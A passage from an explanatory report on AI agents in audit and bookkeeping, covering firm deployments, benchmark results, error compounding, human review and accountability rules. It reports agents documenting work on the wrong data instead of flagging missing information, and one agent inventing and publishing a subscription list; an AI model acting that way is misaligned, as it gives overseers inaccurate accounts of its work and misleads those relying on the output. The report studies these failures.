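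Kobie reports that people on the AI side still told the agents what to do, supplied data from earlier audits, checked the work throughout and signed off the results. Burnet also said that the technology could not yet handle thousands of audits. KPMG was assessing its own system, and asking better questions does not necessarily lead to better conclusions.

Some of the judgement went into building the agents. Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm* reports that two partners, a director, senior managers and junior staff built them over four months. *EY leverages AI for audit* (Cohn, 2026) reports that EY is also turning auditors into AI developers. An auditor who decides what an agent should treat as an exception makes that judgement once for every audit that uses the agent, so a mistake in it can affect all of those audits.

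Other large firms already use agents on ordinary audits. EY is rolling them out globally. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *Deloitte Unveils Connected Agentic Intelligence in Deloitte Omnia* that Deloitte brought its new and existing audit agents into a single framework in June. Cohn (2026) reports in *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight* that PwC has expanded its use of AI while trying to keep it under human control.

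In bookkeeping, AI already classifies transactions and automates some month-end entries, and start-ups promise much more. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) describes Digits, a US company that says it uses generative AI to automate the entire accounting process. Digits tested 19 leading models on 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 small businesses. No general-purpose model classified more than 70% correctly, though Digits' own system did better. Digits has a commercial interest in that result, and the models it tested are now over a year old. An earlier start-up, Bench, spent 13 years trying to automate bookkeeping and had nearly 40,000 customers when it suddenly closed its platform in December 2024.

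Developers want to automate work across most of the finance department. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) tests a catalogue of 200 business agents, of which 69 are for finance, including agents that match payments with invoices and settle charges between companies in a group. The catalogue doesn't show which tasks companies have handed over to agents.

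### How well agents do multi-step work

The closest test to junior audit work is *FinancialAuditBench* (2026). Huang, Babu and colleagues, several of whom work for the company Modus Audit, built records for six fictitious companies, with an average of 179 files each. AI agents had to complete workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record their tests and conclusions. Licensed auditors helped prepare about ten checks for each workpaper, and an agent passed only if its workpaper met all of them.

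The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, met 96% of the individual checks but fully passed only 69% of the workpapers, because small error rates add up across checks. If a workpaper had ten checks, each with an independent 96% chance of success, it would pass all ten about two thirds of the time. A workpaper that passes may still contain errors, since the checks cover only part of it.

The agents attempted each task eight times, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 44% of the tasks. If every attempt had the same 69% chance of passing, the model would pass all eight on only about 5% of tasks. It must therefore be dependable on some tasks and inconsistent on others. A firm can identify the inconsistent tasks by running each task repeatedly during testing, then concentrate its reviewers on them.

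Agents typically took 7 to 12 minutes on tasks that auditors estimated would take them 2 to 12 hours. Those estimates leave out senior review, which the agents sometimes made harder. They wrote too much about how they reached an answer and explained less clearly what the evidence showed.

One type of error is a particular problem for review by exception, which depends on the system to recognise exceptions. When necessary information was missing, agents sometimes carried out the procedure with whatever they had rather than leaving the item open. In one case, the task was to examine events after the year end, but the file had no data for that period, and the agent documented work on the current year's transactions instead. By contrast, the trainee in the FRC's bad-debt illustration went to his manager because he was uneasy.

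Scores are much lower in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a July test of bookkeeping and month-end tasks at ten fictitious companies. The best model met 56% of the criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of tasks completely right in all eight attempts, and on 58% of the tasks no model succeeded even once. The researchers chose tasks because three earlier models had done badly on them, so these figures are a poor guide to how often AI fails at typical bookkeeping. Newer models have also replaced some of those tested.

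Benchek and colleagues examined 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models and classed between 59% and 79% of each model's failures as failures of reasoning. The models often found the right documents but applied the wrong basis to them. For example, one model released $15,000 of restricted donations because it treated a programme director's report as the donor's written permission.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026) found something similar when agents built financial spreadsheets. Among the strongest agents, 85% of erroneous attempts came from misreading the task or lacking professional judgement, and 13% from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For weaker agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. Stronger agents made far fewer building errors, but not fewer misreadings or errors of judgement. As the tools improve, a reviewer who mainly recomputes figures will therefore catch a smaller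 share of the errors.

AI agents also have to improve on ordinary software. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, created fictitious Brazilian tax filings with planted defects. They charged each system the expected fine for every defect it missed and 250 reais for every false alarm. A strong set of fixed rules was hard to beat. When they added an AI agent to those rules for 60 fictitious companies, the agent found 9 more real defects and raised 123 false alarms. Adding the agent was slightly cheaper on average than using the rules alone, though the difference could be due to chance, and it cost more for 45 of the 54 companies where the costs differed.

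The same AI model did better when it only transcribed scanned pages while the fixed rules did the checking. The total cost was lower than with the agent for 54 companies and higher for none. Theodoro and Theodoro call these results exploratory because one of their checks failed. Real filings are also messier than invented ones. Still, the result suggests that if a firm can write down the criteria for a task, it should try fixed rules before giving the task to an agent.

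### Do errors compound from month to month?

Errors grew in the one test that followed the same books over time. Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers in New York, gave AI models a year of financial data from a real software company and compared their accounts with a human accountant's. Public Accountant reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before fully interpreting the data, and then had difficulty correcting their mistakes.

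That test dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so it is uncertain whether today's agents would drift in the same way. The July 2026 bookkeeping test cannot settle this because it covers only one month-end for each company.

Newer tests outside accounting show the mechanism persists. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, between 52% and 69% of failures came from handling earlier work badly. The most common type was a step that was correct in itself but relied on a wrong earlier result. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes an agent that had to list someone's subscriptions. At step 14, it left the banking app without opening the automatic payments. It then invented a list, saved it and published it. The error became identifiable only at step 64.

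*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) explains why such errors are hard to see. Later steps reuse the early mistake as if it were correct, so the final result can be consistent and still wrong. For example, an agent might charge the whole £12,000 insurance bill to January. That month's profit would be £11,000 too low and each later month's £1,000 too high. The annual total would still be right, so a year-end check would find nothing, although managers would have had the wrong profit every month.

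Errors also accumulate even when one doesn't cause another. In the posting example, the 104 errors left each month add up to 1,248 over a year. A monthly control point helps most if the reviewer compares the balances with something outside the ledger, such as a bank statement or a supplier's records, because last month's AI-prepared accounts may contain the same mistake.

### The case for removing human review

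If the AI is more accurate than the accountant reviewing its work, her review can make the books worse. Suppose she checks the 9,500 confident postings and wrongly changes just 1% of the correct ones. She fixes 64 errors but introduces 94. Her review improves the books only if she wrongly changes fewer than about 0.7% of the correct entries. At the same 1% rate, she would introduce about 4 errors into the 500 flagged postings and fix 96. The argument for removing human review is therefore strong for the confident postings but weak for the flagged ones.

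Experiments confirm that people using AI can do worse than the AI alone. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, people who saw the AI's suggestions would have scored at least 18 percentage points higher if they had accepted all of them.

A person working with an AI can also do worse than a person alone, as happened in Vicente and Matute's experiments on the one type of tissue sample that the AI always got wrong. Whether the person or the AI performs better can thus depend on the type of case. The accuracy formula for reliance implies that the two together outperform either alone only if the person can tell when to overrule the AI. Accountants may be better at this than laypeople were, at least in work they know well.

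Another AI could take over some of the reviewing. When Huang, Babu and colleagues asked models to correct completed workpapers, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the share that fully passed from 29% to 62%. But some workpapers got worse, and more than a third still did not fully pass. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that did the work, so the FRC suggests using different models.

Removing human review makes the most sense where the right answer is known, mistakes are small and reversible, and the firm has enough cases to measure the error rate. Matching payments to invoices often meets these conditions, but estimating a bank's loan-loss allowance does not, because there is no known correct figure.

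### Cases the system has not met before

Defenders of human review reply that an average accuracy rate mostly reflects ordinary cases, while judgement matters most in rare and unfamiliar ones. An AI that handles 98% of postings correctly may have no sound basis for recording the first contract of a new kind, or a sale that managers arranged to inflate the year's profit.

How well sampling works depends on how the rare cases arise. Suppose the company buys a competitor, and in the first month the software misposts 300 of the competitor's unfamiliar transactions with high confidence. Added to the usual 80, these make 380 errors among the 9,500 high-confidence postings. A random sample of 200 would contain about eight errors, and the chance of it containing none is below 0.1%. Sampling works well in this case, provided that the reviewer recognises the errors.

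A single misleading £5 million sale is much harder to catch. The same sample has only about a 2% chance of including it, and the software may give it a high confidence score because the paperwork is in order. Its size, its timing or the people involved have to be grounds for sending it to a person for review. The firm can write rules to select such items, but a person who knows the business may notice one that no rule describes.

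A person who sees the sale may still misjudge it. If she handles only exceptions, she may lose her sense of what an ordinary transaction looks like, which she needs to recognise a strange one. Besides measuring the error rate, the monthly random sample could help her keep that sense, since nearly all of its 200 postings would be ordinary. For this to work, she would have to decide on the right entry for each one before looking at what the software had posted.

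## Does personal responsibility keep human judgement real?

An accountant still signs the result whether she checks every posting or only a monthly sample. Professional rules rely heavily on that signature, on the assumption that someone who must sign a conclusion, and may later have to defend it to an inspector or a court, will think it through first. Critics reply that a partner may go on signing audits after she has lost the ability to tell whether the work is sound, and then take the blame for errors she had no real chance of catching.

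### What a name on the report changes

In the late 2000s the UK began requiring audit partners to sign reports in their own name as well as the firm's. In a 2013 study, Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found signs of better audits after the change, along with higher fees. But researchers found no clear improvement after similar rules took effect in the Netherlands and in the United States, where firms had to name the partner in a public filing.

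The mixed results suggest that adding a name does not reliably improve the work. They do not show that responsibility is useless, because these rules only made an already responsible person more visible.

A rough calculation shows why AI may weaken the incentive. For a reviewer who thinks only of her own interests,

benefit of checking = chance the output is wrong × chance she catches it × chance the error would otherwise come to light × cost to her if it does

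Suppose an accountant who checks an AI's work catches 80% of its errors, 5% of missed errors come to light, and each of those costs her £50,000 in fines and lost earnings. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking an item is worth £200 to her. If it is wrong 2% of the time, checking is worth £40, which may be less than the value of her time. Most accountants also care about doing the job properly, which this calculation leaves out. Regulators can raise the share of missed errors that come to light by inspecting more audits, and the penalty by imposing larger fines, but neither makes her better at recognising an error.

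### Blame without control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Her examples came from fields such as aviation, but an audit partner could be in the same position. If a contract-scoring tool like the one in the FRC's example gave a contract a low score, the audit team might not read its unusual refund clause, which could leave the company's revenue overstated. The partner could have opened the contract, but nothing in the file gave her a reason to. Her firm chose the tool and set the audit budget, and a supplier may have built the model.

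Audit firms already face part of this problem. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) notes that software suppliers usually limit what they disclose about how they developed a tool, to protect their intellectual property, which makes it hard for firms to establish whether the tool works as intended. Smaller firms buy more of their tools from outside, but the board has heard that some of their leaders avoid these tools for fear of regulatory scrutiny. Their caution is reasonable because they would be answerable for something they cannot inspect, but it may deprive them of useful software.

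Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *AI and trust in the profession* (2026) warns that users who accept AI output uncritically may blame the technology for errors. A rule that accountants always remain responsible removes that excuse, but it does not give them the time, information or skill to do better.

### International standards and the ethics code

International auditing standards require the engagement partner to be involved in the audit as well as sign the report. Under ISA 220 (Revised), the standard on managing the quality of an audit, the partner must be involved enough throughout to have a basis for deciding whether the significant judgements are appropriate. She must also take responsibility for supervising the team and reviewing its work, and personally review the documentation of significant judgements. ISA 230, on documentation, requires a file that would let an experienced auditor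 with no previous connection to the audit understand the work, the conclusions and the main judgements behind them.

A partner who signs without understanding the work has therefore already broken the rules. This is hard to detect, because the file can contain good reasons, including ones written by AI, that she never considered.

The IAASB addressed overreliance in its *Technology Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), which is non-authoritative and predates today's language models. In one example, an auditor testing a company's stock notices that the costing system shows a sharp rise in the price of timber. She remembers colleagues saying in a team discussion that timber prices were falling, but she uses the system's figure because the company built the system specifically to track costs. A stronger sense of responsibility might have helped her, because she already had the knowledge to challenge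 the figure.

In June 2025 the board began examining how two of its standards, ISA 220 and the one on firms' quality management, apply to new technology. Its working assumption was that non-authoritative material might be the quickest and most effective way to help, but it had not ruled out changing the standards.

A separate board, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), writes the international ethics code. The code's technology provisions took effect in December 2024. Under the code, objectivity includes avoiding undue reliance on technology. An accountant who intends to use a tool's output must decide whether the output is appropriate for the purpose. She considers, for example, whether she can understand and explain the tool, or has access to an expert who can, and whether anyone has properly tested it. This provision comes closest to answering the crumple-zone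 objection, because it requires her to consider whether she can answer for the output before she uses it. In July 2026 the board published a short overview of the subject. *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI* (Buttery, 2026) summarises the board's concern that technology can challenge professional judgement and obscure accountability.

### The UK and Irish draft statement

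The *Draft statement to the accountancy profession* (2026) applies the code to AI. CCAB, the joint committee of five UK and Irish accountancy bodies, published it for consultation in June. The draft's central principle is that using AI does not reduce an accountant's personal responsibility. She should not "recklessly" associate herself with AI output that she has not adequately validated. If pressure or cost-cutting threatens her compliance with the code and no safeguard reduces the threat enough, she must decline or stop the work. The listed threats include pressure to meet a deadline by submitting AI output without checking its sources.

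The advice is harder to follow when AI acts by itself. CCAB tells accountants to always check AI-generated data against authoritative sources, which would take 83 hours a month in the earlier example of 10,000 postings. For agents, it recommends "constrained autonomy", with limits set by the accountant, monitoring, and possibly a switch to shut the agent down. The accountant remains responsible for the outcome, but CCAB accepts that it can be difficult to trace how an agent reached a decision, and it does not explain how much monitoring would be enough.

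CCAB used several AI tools to draft the statement. Its ethics group combined and refined the drafts, and technical specialists from the member bodies reviewed the result. CCAB took full responsibility for the statement. The published version still contains "took" for "tool" and "beach" for "breach". These errors are harmless and look more like human typing mistakes than AI errors, but several expert reviewers missed them in a ten-page document about careful checking.

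### The United States has no AI auditing standard

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of US listed companies, had issued no AI-specific standard by November 2026. Its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists active projects on subjects including fraud, going concern and auditor independence, but none on AI. A research project covers data and technology. Staff also plan guidance on "super intelligence" in company reporting and in audits. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI. Bramwell (2026), in *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term*, reports that the president wants to rebrand the technology.

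Auditors therefore work under general rules. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, explains that recent amendments on audit evidence and responding to risk apply fully to 2026 audits. The amendments cover technology-assisted analysis of electronic information but do not specifically address AI or how firms govern it. Many firms believe the existing standards permit AI, although the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this.

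The largest firms want help interpreting existing rules more than they want new ones. Going Concern's *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in* quotes their letters to the regulator from summer 2026. PwC called AI the board's "foremost priority" and asked for guidance soon. EY warned that premature or overly prescriptive standards could hinder innovation. Deloitte accepted that moving too slowly would also leave auditors without the guidance they need. The firms benefit from keeping their freedom, but they are probably right that a detailed rule about today's tools would soon be outdated. The American Institute of CPAs issued a practice aid for private-company auditors in October. Bacudo's (2026) *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* reports that it covers AI use by both companies and their auditors.

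On 3 December, Kurt Hohl, chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, issued a statement reminding company managers of their responsibilities when using AI. Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) records it. According to a Chinese news summary, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), managers cannot transfer responsibility for the accounts to a technology supplier, and Hohl regards overreliance on AI as a failure of human accountability. He says companies should review output more heavily until they have established that a system is reliable. They may then gradually stop checking every output in real time, but they must keep overseeing the system.

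Hohl's position is more realistic than telling accountants to check everything. It makes managers answerable for the decisions they made about how to design, deploy and monitor the system. It works less well where the supplier does not share the information managers would need to judge the system's reliability.

### Experiments on accountability

The best-known experiment on accountability and automation bias tested students rather than accountants. In 2000 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had them perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Some students expected to have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both commission and omission.

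This supports the professional rules, provided that people answer for the accuracy of their work. An audit manager has a reason to open the loan file if her firm judges her on accuracy. If it judges her mainly on hours and deadlines, she has a reason to skip the file, even though her name is on the work.

The evidence from professionals is less clear. Two years earlier, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had tested experienced airline pilots in a simulator. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The second finding is only a correlation, and careful pilots may simply feel more responsible. The pilots were also used to being responsible for passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. The same could be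 true of audit partners, who are used to inspections.

Accounting research helps explain when accountability works. In 1993 Jane Kennedy distinguished biases caused by too little effort from biases that more effort cannot remove. She found that accountability reduced business students' tendency to give too much weight to the last evidence they read. In a 1995 study, she found that people who already knew how a case had turned out could not set that knowledge aside, even when they were held accountable.

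The distinction applies to AI review. A manager who skips a source she could easily check may make the effort if she is held personally responsible. The accountants at AccComp did not know that anyone had to record depreciation differences, so more pressure would not have made them aware of the missing step. Pressure applied years earlier, however, might have persuaded the firm to keep training them.

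Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological research in 1999 and concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn of it before forming a view and do not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should also be well informed and care about accuracy and how people reached their decision. People who know the audience's preference tend to move towards it, and those who have already committed to a choice tend to defend it. An auditor often knows that the audit partner wants to finish on budget with a satisfied client. She may also accept an AI-drafted conclusion before she thinks about having to justify it.

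### When fear of blame distorts the decision

Fear of blame can make a reviewer too ready to accept AI advice or too ready to reject it, depending on which mistake would cost her more. Suppose she thinks the AI is wrong with probability *q*. If she cares only about blame, she will override it when

*q* × blame for wrongly following > (1 − *q*) × blame for wrongly overriding

If an auditor would be blamed equally for wrongly overriding the AI and wrongly following it, she overrides when she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overriding brings three times as much blame, she overrides only when she is more than 75% sure that the AI is wrong. If wrongly following brings three times as much, she overrides when she is more than 25% sure. The last two thresholds depend on how blame is assigned, not on what is best for investors.

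The clearest evidence of an incentive to accept AI advice comes from medicine. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 US adults to judge, as jurors might, a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor less harshly for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice gave no similar protection. A doctor facing jurors like these would be safer agreeing with an AI that recommended the usual treatment, even if she had doubts. The study measured observers' judgements, not doctors' behaviour, and jurors may judge accountants differently.

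Audit firms can create the same incentive. In 2016 Joseph Brazel and colleagues found that supervisors rated auditors lower when their justified scepticism had not uncovered a misstatement than when it had. Most doubts do not uncover one, so an auditor who challenges the AI's allowance and spends two days confirming it may expect a worse appraisal than a colleague who accepted it.

Software can add to the pressure. The IAASB's 2021 guidance describes a tool that proposes a materiality threshold, the size of error that would matter to readers, and prompts the auditor for an explanation only if she changes it. Accepting the proposal takes no effort, and she does not have to justify it. The board suggests also prompting her to explain why the proposed threshold is appropriate, which would make accepting it about as demanding as changing it.

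Other pressures encourage auditors to reject AI output. Scott Emett and colleagues found that external reviewers rated audit work that used data analytics lower in quality than traditional work that gave the same assurance, because they thought it had taken less effort. An auditor who expects such a reviewer might repeat sound AI work by hand or avoid the tool. In the Heartland experiment, seniors also gave too little weight to a sound AI estimate that the client disputed, but the researchers did not test whether fear of blame was the reason.

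None of these studies tested practising auditors who faced real accountability while using generative AI that was sometimes wrong. The studies support holding people accountable for how carefully they decide, and they give good reason to doubt that harsher penalties for bad outcomes would have the same effect.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Deloitte's Australian report was published with invented references even though a large firm had put its name to the work. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had commissioned the report to review a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations, and published it in July 2025.

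The Associated Press reported that Chris Rudge, the Sydney University researcher who raised the alarm, first noticed a book attributed to a law professor at his university. He had never heard of it, and its title suggested a subject outside her field. He then found up to 20 errors. In October the department published the corrected version. Deloitte refunded the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

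The Australian case involved consulting work, so auditing standards on evidence, supervision and documentation did not apply. *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* (Germer, 2026) treats recent failures to control AI hallucinations at large firms as support for concerns about AI in auditing. The Australian case supports the narrower point that commercial reputation and a client that could demand a refund did not ensure that someone looked up every reference. Looking up references takes effort more than rare expertise, so it is the kind of check that accountability should improve.

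The case provides much less evidence about difficult judgements. Nobody outside Deloitte can tell from the errors whether its staff thought carefully about the welfare system, and correct references would not have shown this either. Rudge's discovery also depended on knowledge of his field. A reviewer without that knowledge would have had to search for the book.

A similar case emerged in Canada in November 2025, when The Independent, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported false citations in a health workforce plan. The province had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for the plan. Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations. The province had released the plan in May, before the Australian errors became public, so the case does not show that the firm failed to learn from them.

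### What inspectors can see

US inspectors have begun to find AI-related problems in audits. CalCPA reports that recent deficiencies were concentrated in journal entry testing, where firms used AI to look for anomalies. The firms had not documented how they calibrated the algorithm, what data it used or how they evaluated false positives. Missing documentation counts as a deficiency even if the AI was right. The article does not identify the inspection reports, so it is hard to judge how common the problem is. These findings are also not fines or other sanctions against individuals.

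Penalising missing records makes sense, because a partner who cannot explain how a tool chose its exceptions has little basis for relying on them, but it also rewards paperwork. CalCPA describes a PCAOB board member's warning that inspectors might demand so much documentation of AI models that AI-assisted work could cost more to defend than manual sampling. Firms would then have a reason to avoid a better procedure. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that the accounting firm RSM asked for inspections to focus on whether auditors "exercised sound judgment in critical areas" rather than on documentation formalities.

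RSM would benefit from lighter documentation rules, but the weakness in inspection described in the request is real. AI can now draft a persuasive rationale for almost any conclusion, so a well-written file is weaker evidence of thought than it used to be. An inspector could learn more by asking the partner to explain, without consulting the file, which assumption in the allowance worried her most and what would have changed her mind.
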